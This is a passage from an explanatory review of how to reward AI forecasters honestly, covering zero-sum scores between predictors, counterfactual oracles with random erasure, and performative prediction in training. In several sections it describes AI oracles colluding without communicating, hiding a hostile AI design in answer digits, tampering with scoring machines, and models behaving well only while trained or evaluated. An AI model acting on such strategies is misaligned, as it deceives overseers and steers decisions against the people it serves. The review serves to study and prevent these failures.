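But the predictors also expect to earn nothing, so they lose out if their research costs them anything. Suppose the firm has settled on one plan and both employees give it a 70% chance. Calling the supplier is worth $125 to an employee if her colleague doesn't call, and saves her from losing $125 if he does. If a call takes $50 worth of time, both will call and end up $50 worse off. To get them to take part, the firm has to pay each a fixed fee of at least $50, so it pays twice for the same information.

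Zero-sum scores also don't stop an employee from interfering with the launch itself. As in Hanson's market, she collects $980 if she secretly guarantees a delay while her colleague still reports 70%. Hudson's result covers only influence over which plan the firm chooses.

The largest cost comes from differences in what the predictors know. Suppose the second employee is wrong about the new supplier but right about the current one, and the firm believes the more favourable forecast. The first employee gains if the firm picks the new supplier, because her colleague's forecast for it is less accurate than hers. She may therefore exaggerate its chances, but by less than her colleague's error, or she would lose money. If an on-time launch is worth $1 million more than a late one, the limits are as follows.

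| Colleague's error about the new supplier | Most she can gain by steering | Most the firm can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $0.80 | $20,000 |
| 10 points | $20 | $100,000 |
| 45 points | $405 | $450,000 |

The two maximums don't occur together, but an employee could still cost the firm tens of thousands of dollars to earn a few dollars herself.

Averaging the forecasts gives less protection. Suppose the chance of an on-time launch is 80% with the current supplier and 10% with the new one, but the second employee thinks it is 50% with the new one. The first employee can report 0% for the current supplier and just over 30% for the new one. Both averages are then about 40%, with the new supplier slightly ahead. The firm switches, the first employee earns about $240, and the chance of an on-time launch falls by 70 percentage points.

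Hudson looked for a rule that would work when each predictor has private information. In progress reports on the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson writes that such a rule is unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions. In the toy experiments, the results were the same when the predictors had different information.

The firm also needs a forecast for every plan, and the plans must be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, so a predictor can still influence what the diner orders there. More detailed plans limit this influence, but there may be thousands of them. The firm can split the plans into two groups, ask what would happen if it chose from each, keep the better group and repeat. With 1,000 plans, this takes about ten comparisons. If an ordinary forecaster first predicts which plan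 the firm will choose, one comparison between that plan and all the rest is enough.

### Collusion between predictors

Two predictors can't take money from the firm by coordinating, because their payments always sum to zero. With three predictors, two can coordinate to profit at the third's expense. Chun and Shachter (2012) prove in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that, under competitive scores based on the usual scoring rules, any group of two or more predictors that leaves out at least one other can profit this way whenever its members disagree.

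For example, if two of three employees put the probability at 60% and 80%, they can both report 70%. Under the quadratic rule, this raises their combined payment by $20, whether the launch is on time or late. The firm still gets the right average for the pair but can't see that they disagree. The gain grows with the square of the difference between their beliefs. An intermediary could collect their forecasts, submit the compromise and keep the profit without telling either of them.

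Collusion is more dangerous when predictors care about something besides their scores. Suppose the new supplier, which has a 10% chance of an on-time launch, offers each employee $1,000 if it gets the contract. An employee acting alone would have to raise her forecast for the new supplier to just over 70%, which would cost her about $720 if the firm believes the more favourable forecast. If the employees collude, they can both forecast 0% for the current supplier and lose nothing. Neither would abandon the agreement, because she would gain $980 but lose the $1,000 bribe.

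With AI predictors, a developer can easily get an equally informed rival by using the same model twice. Hudson used dropout instead of training a second model. A model that is more capable than its rival may spot small differences in knowledge that it can exploit, and using copies removes most of those differences.

But copies may also collude more easily. Hudson's proof assumes that each predictor treats its rival's forecast as fixed. A model might instead reason that its copy will give the same answer it does. It would then expect a payment of zero whether both lied or both told the truth. The $980 reward for reporting differently from its copy would no longer affect its choice, so even a slight preference for one plan could decide what both report. Whether a capable model reasons this way depends on how it makes decisions, which the scoring rule doesn't control.

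### What the second predictor adds

One objection to using a second predictor is that a single expert, paid in shares as Oesterheld and Conitzer propose, is enough to find the best plan and its expected utility. The second predictor adds only the probability of each outcome.

Hudson answers that those probabilities can be valuable in themselves, and that payment in shares requires the principal to say what each outcome is worth. A zero-sum score requires only a record of what happened. Valuing outcomes is often difficult, and payment in shares can fail if the outcome changes the principal's values or ability to report them.

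This advantage is smaller than it looks. A firm that pays in shares has to value only the outcome that occurs, not every outcome in advance. A firm that uses Hudson's method has to compare whole lists of probabilities before it decides, which may be harder. Predictors who know how the firm compares these lists will also know which plans the comparison overrates.

With two experts, the firm could also divide the work. It could pay one expert in shares of the project to recommend a plan, then follow that recommendation and pay the other by the quadratic rule to forecast the result. This keeps both honest even if they know different things, as long as the forecaster can't affect the choice or the outcome. But the firm has to give up a share of the project and measure the project's value.

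Hudson's method also works for some principals who don't maximise an average. For example, a firm might refuse any plan with more than a 5% chance of a faulty launch, however profitable the plan is on average. An adviser with a share in the profits would ignore that limit. Hudson's predictors would respect it if, for each plan, the firm believed whichever of the two forecasts it preferred. If the firm simply averaged the forecasts instead, the method could fail, because such a limit violates the independence axiom.

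### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

A full forecast is useful only if people can take it in. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) use a contest between two predictors to decide which outcomes the forecast should distinguish. They work at Principled Agents, a research nonprofit that Hudson founded.

In their example, a principal decides whether to replace some old software. The old version will probably meet its target, while the new one is more likely to exceed it but also more likely to fail badly. The principal values the four possible outcomes at 10, 9, 5 and 0. When a forecast merges several outcomes, the principal treats them as equally likely.

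| Outcomes in the forecast | Value of old software | Value of new software | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target, meets target, minor failure, major failure | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |

The three-outcome forecast is simpler and leads to the same choice as the full one. The two-outcome forecast hides the difference that matters.

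Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can always get a single predictor to choose the right level of detail, so they add a second. The first predictor proposes a list of outcomes, and the second may split some of them further. If the split changes the principal's decision, the second predictor gains a large reward and the first loses the same amount. Otherwise, the first scores higher the simpler its list is. In equilibrium, the first gives the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision, and the second repeats it. The scores sum to zero to discourage collusion. In another version, a single model without memory plays both roles.

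In one experiment, a model learned to reveal as few pixels of a handwritten digit as possible to a judge. The judge was another model that had to identify the digit. After 400 training steps, the first model revealed an average of 34.9 of the image's 784 pixels, and the judge was right more than 98.5% of the time.

In another experiment, language models chose tests to help a weaker model, the judge, decide which of two programs was better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for tests. Insistent requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but the judge made more mistakes. When the prompt described the contest and told Opus 5 to maximise its score, it gave fewer tests than it did under ordinary prompts that left the judge about as accurate.

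Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models with these rewards. Six learned to give fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly in only one of the eight. The smallest model failed to learn the task, and the largest gained little from training. These experiments extend zero-sum rewards to language models and practical tasks. They test whether a model leaves out important information, but they don't test whether it lies about a rejected plan to steer the decision.

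## Counterfactual oracles and the cost of unread answers

Hudson's method needs a second predictor that knows as much as the first. A principal with one predictor can instead reward it only for answers that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a counterfactual oracle.

The oracle answers first, and a random draw then decides whether people read the answer. Suppose the principal sets the chance of an erasure event at 1%. In an erasure event, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

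Let ε be the chance of erasure, r the oracle's report and q the probabilities of the outcomes when nobody reads the report. The expected reward is

ε × S(r, q) + (1 − ε) × 0

The oracle scores zero whenever people read its report, however they respond, so it gains nothing by influencing them. When the report r is erased, nobody has seen it, so the probabilities q don't depend on it. The oracle is then scored by an ordinary proper scoring rule with fixed probabilities, and it does best by reporting r = q.

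The newspaper's system for predicting bank runs shows the difference. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% if the newspaper publishes no forecast.

| Reported chance of a run | True chance if people read it | Expected payment if every forecast is published and scored | Expected payment with 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | $838 | $4.00 |
| 10% | 10% | $820 | $5.00 |
| 30% | 24.6% | $623 | **$5.80** |
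| 90% | 90% | $820 | −$1.40 |
| 100% | 94.6% | **$892** | −$4.00 |

With erasure, the system no longer gains by announcing a certain run. It does best by reporting 30%.

The incentives are also a hundred times weaker. A 20-point error costs 80 cents on average instead of $80. To restore a human forecaster's usual incentive, the newspaper would have to multiply the scores by 100, and a single erased forecast could then earn or cost her $100,000.

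### Assumptions about the draw, the scoring and the oracle

The oracle must not know the result of the draw when it answers. If it knew that people would read its answer, every answer would earn the same reward, and it would have no reason to give a useful one.

The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw that decides whether its answer is erased. Under the quadratic rule, an oracle that is certain of the outcome earns $1,000 if its answer is erased and nothing otherwise, so it would gain by forcing erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention a score equal to minus the squared error. Under that rule an erased answer scores zero at best, so an uncertain oracle would gain by preventing erasures.

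The scoring machine has to resist tampering and take the outcome from a source fixed in advance. In an online discussion, *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one critic objects that a system clever enough to manipulate its operators might manipulate the machine instead, while nobody is looking at the answers. Another participant replies that the machine can be very simple, since it only has to store a number and measure its distance from the recorded outcome. This simplicity makes tampering harder but doesn't rule it out.

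The oracle must also care only about its reward for the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a very capable oracle that would escape from its operators' control if that increased its reward. Here escape would not increase the reward, because it is already settled when people read the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the aim as ensuring that the system never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so. An oracle that cared about later questions would have both, since it could use an answer that people read to make those questions easier.

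Like Hudson's scores, the design doesn't stop an employee from profiting by delaying the launch herself.

### What a thousand scored answers cost

With a 1% chance of erasure, a principal needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. The table assumes 100 questions a day.

| Chance of erasure | Questions needed | Time needed | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 days | 1,000 |
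| 1% | 100,000 | 2.7 years | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 27 years | 1,000 |

The last column never changes because nobody could use any of the scored answers. If an answer is worth $10,000 to the firm, 1,000 scored answers cost it $10 million at any erasure rate. A lower rate spreads that loss over more questions, but the oracle learns more slowly. The firm also has to wait for each outcome, so a forecast about next year can't improve the oracle until then.

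Armstrong and O'Rourke let one draw cover many questions and add the scores together. If the firm asks 100 questions at a time, it needs only ten erasures to collect 1,000 scores. But outcomes in the same batch may depend on the same events. If a hundred sales forecasts all fail because of one recession, the oracle learns less from them than it would if they had failed for unrelated reasons.

Developers can avoid much of the wait by training the system on historical records first. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that erasures then keep supplying fresh cases as the world changes and old records become less relevant. The system also can't behave well only on the questions that will count, because it can't tell in advance which ones those are.

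The system may learn the wrong thing if its learning method treats the zero reward for a read answer as a measure of that answer's quality. With the squared-error penalty, zero is a perfect score, so every read answer would look perfect. The developers can avoid this by not updating the system after those answers.

The other difficulty is that if the system starts untrained and erasures are very rare, people would read a great many nearly random answers before it learned anything, and one of them might happen to be harmful. Training on old records first would shorten this period. Another participant thought the chance of the system producing a dangerous message at random was negligible.

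In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes still consider the method expensive and slow, and note that it gives up opportunities to learn. If 1% of forecasts are erased, the system learns nothing from the other 99%, even though the firm can see how they turned out.

### Which questions suit the design

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if nobody saw the forecast earned 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6.

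The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. The stronger the reaction to a published forecast, the further that forecast can be from the outcome.

| Question | Scoring after an erasure | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| How much rain will fall next month? | A rain gauge | High, since rain doesn't react to forecasts |
| What will this company earn next year? | Published accounts | High if few investors act on the forecast |
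| Will this medical treatment work? | Possible only if someone runs the trial anyway | High |
| Will this bank suffer a run? | The bank's records | A warning, but not the chance once depositors have read it |
| Is this law just? | No agreed measurement | None, since the oracle can't learn from scores |

Heitzig objects that the forecast assumes nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it knows that assumption is false, so the forecast describes the wrong world. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A manager deciding whether to send more engineers needs to know the chance of an on-time launch if nobody intervenes. A colleague booking advertising for launch day needs to know the chance after the manager has intervened, which the oracle doesn't give her.

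In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask oracles. His announcement, *Contest*, gives the example of choosing among a million research projects. The oracle names the team it expects to beat the others most consistently. If that answer is erased, the principal funds two teams at random and compares them a year later.

The principal can check the oracle's choice of team only if the random draw includes it. With a million projects and 1% erasure, this would happen about once in 50 million questions. As in a decision market, the principal must sometimes carry out rejected options to learn about them.

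According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries asked what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, who won the prize for counterfactual oracles, suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum. After an erasure, the researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the oracle's versions resemble them. When there is no erasure, the researchers get the oracle's versions early. But a program that judges similarity between texts is harder to make tamper-proof than one that subtracts two numbers.

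### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer and scores every answer. The oracle can choose only from a list that its operators have checked for dangerous messages. In one example, it names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If there are m companies and its choice comes in k-th place, the reward is

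(m − k)/(m − 1)

This is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. It takes only a thousand questions to get a thousand scored answers, and no answers are lost.

The principal gives up long answers, explanations, and the protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. If investors buy the shares the oracle names, their buying makes the forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is still the best after people hear it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

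A forecast rounded to the nearest percentage point has only 101 possible values, so the newspaper's system could already count as a low-bandwidth oracle. It can't send readers a persuasive message, but it can still cause a bank run by publishing a forecast of 100%.

Splitting a long answer among several oracles is also risky. Suppose the operators trust any five-bit message, of which there are 32, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the 1,024 combinations may include a dangerous message even if every half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the operators can check and score one half before asking for the other.

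When the low-bandwidth oracle is asked which option is best, the principal needs a comparison to score its answer. The principal can fund the project the oracle recommends alongside one chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The principal then has to fund a second project for every answer.

### When other oracles' answers remain visible

After an oracle's answer is erased, a principal who needs an answer will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle may anticipate it and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators would still want the answer and would reword the question and ask again.

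Separate organisations can cause the same problem even if each follows its own rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When one company's answer is erased, the market can still react to the other's.

Suppose two oracles predict the profit of the fictional company that would earn 6 without a forecast, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see. If one oracle predicts 6 and investors read it, the company earns 7.8. The other oracle learns from the cases where its own answer was erased, so it learns to predict 7.8. In response, the first learns to predict 8.9. They continue until both predict 10.5, which comes true because investors read it.

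If two newspapers' systems both forecast a 90% chance of a bank run, neither gains by going back to 30%, because even when one forecast is erased, depositors read the other and the chance of a run is still 90%.

The organisations can train on a world without forecasts only when all the answers are erased at once. If a separate, independent random draw decides whether each answer is erased, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances. It stays at 1% if they all share one draw.

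| Oracles, each with 1% erasure | Chance that all are erased, independent draws | Questions for 1,000 such cases, independent draws | Questions for 1,000 such cases, shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 trillion | 100,000 |

If five organisations drew independently, each would have to raise the share of answers it erases to about 40% to reach a 1% joint chance of erasure.

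A shared draw leaves far fewer answers unread, but rival organisations would have to submit to common control and give up their answers at the same time. Each would also have a strong reason to cheat, since a private forecast is most valuable when no competitor has one.

### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

So far each oracle has treated the others' answers as fixed. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong considers oracles that cooperate. An oracle is rewarded only when its own answer is erased. When that happens, there is still a 99% chance that people read its partner's answer, because each answer is erased independently with probability 1%. Each oracle could therefore use its answer to raise the other's reward.

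The oracles can do this without exchanging messages. An oracle might reason that a similar system will make the same choice, as Hudson's copies might. If the two newspapers' systems each assume that the other will report the same figure, both again do best by announcing that a run is certain, because an erased forecast of 100% earns $892 when depositors have read the same forecast elsewhere.

In Armstrong's own, more extreme example, each oracle's answer contains the design of a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. The oracles could hide the design in the last digits of a number, where it would barely affect their accuracy. Two counterfactual oracles would be enough, while low-bandwidth oracles would need more partners, each contributing a small piece of the design.

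Building only one oracle, or using a shared draw, doesn't help if the oracle suspects that others exist outside the arrangement. One participant in the discussion pointed out that less knowledgeable oracles have more reason to suspect this, so the problem could appear early. Another replied that the oracles' plan works only if people build the hostile AI before the forecast falls due, which makes it unlikely at first. Rounding the answers would also leave less room for a hidden design. Armstrong accepts that whether oracles would attempt this depends on how they make decisions and on what precautions their operators take.

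The contest exposed a related danger. A participant called cousin_it proposed asking the oracle for the message its user would want to send back from a week in the future. After an erasure, the user lives through the week and writes the message, and the machine compares it with the oracle's prediction.

But cousin_it noticed that a hostile AI that took over during that week could write the message itself. An accurate oracle would predict that message and, when there was no erasure, deliver it to people a week early. If an oracle looking further ahead also gave answers during that week, a message could pass back through a chain of forecasts from a much later date. Armstrong awarded $150 for this discovery.

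In the discussion that followed, cousin_it agreed that people could break such chains by using no oracles for N days after an N-day forecast is erased. Clients could buy "erasure insurance" to cover their losses. If an answer is worth $10,000 and has a 1% chance of erasure, the fair premium is $100 plus the expected cost of the pause.

Longer forecasts mean more time spent waiting. Suppose a firm asks one question a day, with a 1% chance of erasure each time. It spends about 7% of its time waiting if it asks about the week ahead, and 78% if it asks about the year ahead. Even with these pauses, a hostile AI that arose during the erased period could send its message back one step.

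### Erasing the answer only in a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids losing answers by moving the erasure into the model the oracle plans with. The oracle learns a model of how the world develops, then plans with a version of it in which people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle answers. It works out which answer would best predict events in that imaginary world and displays that answer in the real one.

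People can then read every answer, but the oracle has to predict what would happen if the screen were blank, and its records contain no such cases because people always see an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures provide the missing evidence, and Holtman compares them to the exploratory actions that learning systems take to gather data.

Holtman suggests looking instead at past cases in which people got an answer to an unrelated question. Someone who reads a rainfall forecast learns nothing about the bank, so her behaviour may show what depositors do without a bank forecast. The comparison could mislead if a blank screen itself alarms depositors, just as readers might be alarmed if a newspaper that always publishes a bank forecast suddenly printed none.

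A firm could check the model by erasing a few real forecasts. But in 100 erased forecasts of 50%, luck alone can move the share of events that happen by about ten percentage points either way, so the firm would notice only large errors. Holtman also repeats Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning that the answer becomes harder to interpret if the people in the imaginary world respond to a blank screen by consulting a second oracle.

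### Asking a model to assume that nobody will read its answer

Later proposals make the erasure part of the question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a predictive model that a random number generator has produced the number that means "ignore the predictor's output", then having the model predict what follows. To prevent several models from predicting one another, the question should also specify that the predicted world contains no other powerful AI systems, or that people there ignore them.

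That requirement makes the predicted world less like the real one. Rubi and Johannes note that a world without AI could still produce useful safety research, but its policies for delaying advanced AI would be poor guides to ours. Developers also have no outcomes from a world where oracles are impossible, so they can't train a system on them.

Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the hidden answer with a fixed forecast from a simpler system. The oracle then predicts what happens when people read that forecast. If the newspaper's substitute is 30%, the oracle learns to report 24.6%. If the substitute is 10%, the oracle reports 10%, which remains accurate when published. But whoever chooses the substitute can influence which self-fulfilling forecast the oracle reports, so the oracle must not control that choice.

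*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also proposes asking the system for probabilities on the assumption that someone deletes the answer immediately. It warns that if this assumption contradicts what the system has learned, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. A second copy of the system would judge whether showing people the answer might cause harm, without changing the answer.

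In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of the system's published predictions never influence its training. The principal can then read every answer, because none are erased, and the system can forecast what will happen after people read its answer. But a fixed dataset goes out of date, and this approach lacks the new outcomes that erasures would have supplied to correct it.

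## What payment means for a trained AI predictor

A firm that pays ten employees under the principal-aligned quadratic rule may owe them $20,000, but a developer who trains ten models under the same rule owes nothing. A reward in training is only a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the model. Shi and colleagues' theorem still holds for those numbers, but they no longer represent money owed.

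Some other payments are also unnecessary when the forecaster is a trained model. The firm had to add fixed sums to an employee's pay because she could refuse to forecast, and it couldn't collect $250,000 from an adviser with no savings. A model can't refuse or go bankrupt, and the developer can make its reward as negative as they like.

### Costs that remain when rewards are free

Each scheme still costs the developer something, usually data, computing time or bad decisions.

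| Scheme | Cost with a human forecaster | Cost with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-aligned bonus | Up to $2,000 per forecaster | More scored outcomes, if the model learns by trial and error |
| Exponential scoring rule | Very unequal stakes | Almost no training signal over much of the range |
| Random decisions | Single payments of up to $450,000 | Bad plans carried out, and few scores for each |
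| Share in the result | $300,000 to outweigh a $50,000 interest | Many trials, and a measure of what each outcome is worth |
| Zero-sum scores | Fees for two forecasters | Computing time for a second forecast |
| Erasure | Scores multiplied by 100 | One lost answer for every scored answer |

The bonus for an on-time launch increases the amount of data needed for training because it makes the rewards noisier. At a forecast of 70%, it widens the gap between the rewards for an on-time and a late launch from 0.8 to 2.8, which multiplies the variance of the reward by about 12. A model that learns by trying forecasts and seeing the rewards then needs about 12 times as many launches to compare two forecasts as well as it could without the bonus.

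Shares have a similar drawback. Suppose a model learns to recommend plans from whether earlier projects succeeded, and one plan has a 60% chance of success while another has 50%. After about 200 trials of each, the difference between them is twice as large as the typical error in measuring it. If the second plan's chance were 59%, reaching that ratio would take about 19,000 trials of each.

A large multiplier for random decisions costs no money in itself, but somebody still has to carry out the bad plans. Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. In the example with ten launch plans and a 1% chance of departing from the best one, each inferior plan is chosen once in 900 decisions on average. If the model needs 1,000 outcomes for each of the nine, the firm has to make about 900,000 decisions and depart from the best plan 9,000 times.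 At $1 million per departure, that costs $9 billion, and a smaller chance of departing only spreads the loss over more decisions. The same experiment is cheap when the choice is between two versions of a web page and a bad choice might cost a dollar.

The multiplier can also destabilise training, because one rare outcome changes the model 900 times as much as it otherwise would. A developer could cap the multiplier at 100, but that would reduce the penalty for a dishonest prediction about an unlikely plan to a ninth of what it should be and restore some of the incentive to steer the decision.

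### When a reward cannot replace money

Unlike an employee, who values money before a firm hires her, a model has no prior interest in its reward, which only determines which parameters training keeps. The developer therefore spends little on rewards but can't be sure the trained model cares about them.

Suppose a trained system favours one plan because that plan gives it more computing power. Boutilier's method would subtract the value of the extra computing power from the system's reward. The developer would have to know how strong the preference is, and the deduction could work only during training, because the system receives no reward afterwards. A system that can tell when it is in training might also recommend the better plan during training, then switch to the one that gives it more computing power once training ends. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect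 when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

The principal could instead offer such a system something it does value, such as more computing power. That payment would use real resources, and the overpayment theorem would apply again. If each of ten systems needed a bonus to keep it from causing a delay, the principal would have to provide all ten.

Paying in shares also rewards an AI system for bringing about certain outcomes, and people who want an oracle usually want to avoid training a system to do that.

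### Whether training gives the model a stake

So far we have assumed that a forecaster looks for whichever report earns the most. Training doesn't always produce a forecaster like that.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a loop in which developers fit a model to the world and release it, and the release changes that world. Researchers distinguish two kinds of forecast at which such a loop might end. A forecast is performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score, taking its own influence into account. It is performatively stable if, in the world it produces, no other forecast would score better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

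In the launch example with an influence of 0.25, the optimal forecast is 80%, which makes the true chance 72.5%. The stable forecast is 70%, which is accurate.

Retraining leads to the stable forecast. Suppose the firm publishes a forecast of 80%, records the outcomes of many launches, and fits a new model to them. The new model forecasts 72.5%, and the next two rounds produce forecasts of 70.6% and 70.2%. In each round the firm treats the recorded outcomes as given, so training never rewards the model for having changed them.

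Most training works in much smaller steps, but the same thing happens. A small change in a forecast affects its expected score through its accuracy and through its influence on the outcome. Ordinary training leaves out the influence, because it takes a recorded outcome and calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been different and the outcome the same. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average step is then

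G″(r)·(f(r) − r)

This is the accuracy term from the earlier formula for a forecaster's expected payment, without the term that contains her stake. It is zero only at a fixed point, as long as the curve bends there. The bonus for an on-time launch also doesn't affect this kind of training, since it doesn't depend on the forecast.

Another way to remove the stake is to train for low regret. Regret is measured against a rival who hears each forecast before making its own and is scored on the same outcome. The rival does best by reporting the true chance given the forecast it has heard. The forecaster's regret is the rival's total score minus the forecaster's. On the $1,000 scale, reporting 80% when the true chance is 72.5% adds $11.25 of regret each time, although it earns $10 more than an honest forecast would. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero if and only if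 average error does.

If regret were instead measured against a rival that faced the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused, a forecaster could avoid regret only by exploiting its influence as well as possible.

Some reactions to a forecast keep training from settling on a prediction. In Hudson's hospital example, patients get extra care only if their predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. Gradient training raises the forecast when patients die without that care and lowers it when they survive with it, so the forecast keeps crossing the threshold.

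### Which fixed point training reaches

The bank-run example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table follows two newspapers that retrain their systems after each round of published forecasts. The newspapers differ only in their starting points.

| Round | First newspaper's forecast | Second newspaper's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 24.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 73.8% |
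| 5 | 11.2% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 88.0% |

Any starting prediction below 60% leads to 10%, and any above it leads to 90%, so the first newspaper's readers end up with a sound bank and the second's with a probable collapse. Neither system gains anything by choosing which prediction it settles on. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this could be safer than a system that picks the fixed point with the highest score, but it makes the bank's survival depend on where training happened to start.

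The 60% forecast is accurate, but retraining moves the predictor away from it. Near 60%, a one-point change in the forecast changes the true chance by 1.2 points, so small errors grow. The same change moves the true chance by 0.4 points near 10% and 0.64 points near 90%, so errors there shrink.

Conditional forecasts avoid the choice if their conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in that case, suitable training finds parameters that are correct and don't change when developers retrain.

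Influence also makes the data less informative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from one group of people and then make predictions about a larger one, such as an app's existing users and everyone who might join. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues find a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, but they also find that retraining on the distorted sample can improve the guarantees for the wider population.

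### How the incentive can return

Whether training rewards influence depends on the method. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning makes a forecast more likely if a high score followed it, whatever the reason for the score. Q-learning estimates the average score of each possible forecast and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the developer publishes each forecast and scores it on the outcome that follows, both methods would favor a forecast of 80%, which earns $590 in the launch example, over one of 70%, which earns $580. Both would therefore restore the incentive to influence the outcome, which ordinary gradient training leaves out.

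Hudson lists four ways a model could come to manipulate outcomes even if nobody trains it directly on the effects of its forecasts. In one, the model might search internally over several forecasts, estimate the score of each, and report the best. Such a search can improve accuracy, but it can also find forecasts that score well by influencing the outcome.

Market selection outside the training procedure can also favor manipulative forecasters, even if no company intends it. Suppose two companies sell launch forecasts that have an influence of 0.75. One reports the honest 70%, and the other reports 100%, which makes the true chance 92.5%. Customers can't see the true probabilities, so they compare average scores. The honest model averages $580 and the manipulative one $850, so customers buy from the second company.

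A model trained on historical data might also learn to aim for the highest score instead of reporting the truth. Both aims produce the same answers on old records, so training can't distinguish them, but they would produce different answers once people began to act on the forecasts. Finally, Hudson suggests that developers might create powerful models by some process other than gradient updates, in which case the results about gradient steps wouldn't apply.

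### Early experiments with an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a learner would gain by following it but doesn't learn to do so. They tested how easily a change in the training method could lead a learner to follow such an incentive.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger one now. Ordinary gradient training almost never produced this strategy.

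Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. The learners that had made their own future easier scored better, so the method copied them. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the scoring formula had not changed.

Their second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward, but cooperating adds a full point to the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so they expected it to defect. With population-based training, it often cooperated. Q-learning failed the test even without an outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The rounds in which it cooperated tended to have higher rewards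 because it had usually cooperated in the round before, so it learned to associate cooperating with higher reward.

A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any change it makes. In both tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level seen in ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

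It did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations affected readers' interests and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner needs some skill before it can exploit this kind of incentive.

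These systems were tiny, and their environments were designed to include an incentive to influence outcomes. But a developer who releases several versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the best live record manually runs much the same outer loop.

### Language models trained on real events

Developers now train language models directly on forecasting. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a system that learns to look for evidence and report probabilities as an event approaches. After the event, a proper scoring rule scores the system's forecasts from several earlier dates. Training on several dates gave consistent gains over training on a single date, and the model improved both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

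*AlphaBet* also shows that a proper scoring rule can stop guaranteeing honest reporting when it is used inside a training method. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples several answers to one question, rewards those that score above the group's average, and divides the rewards by the standard deviation of the group's scores. According to *AlphaBet*, this division can distort what the model learns to report.

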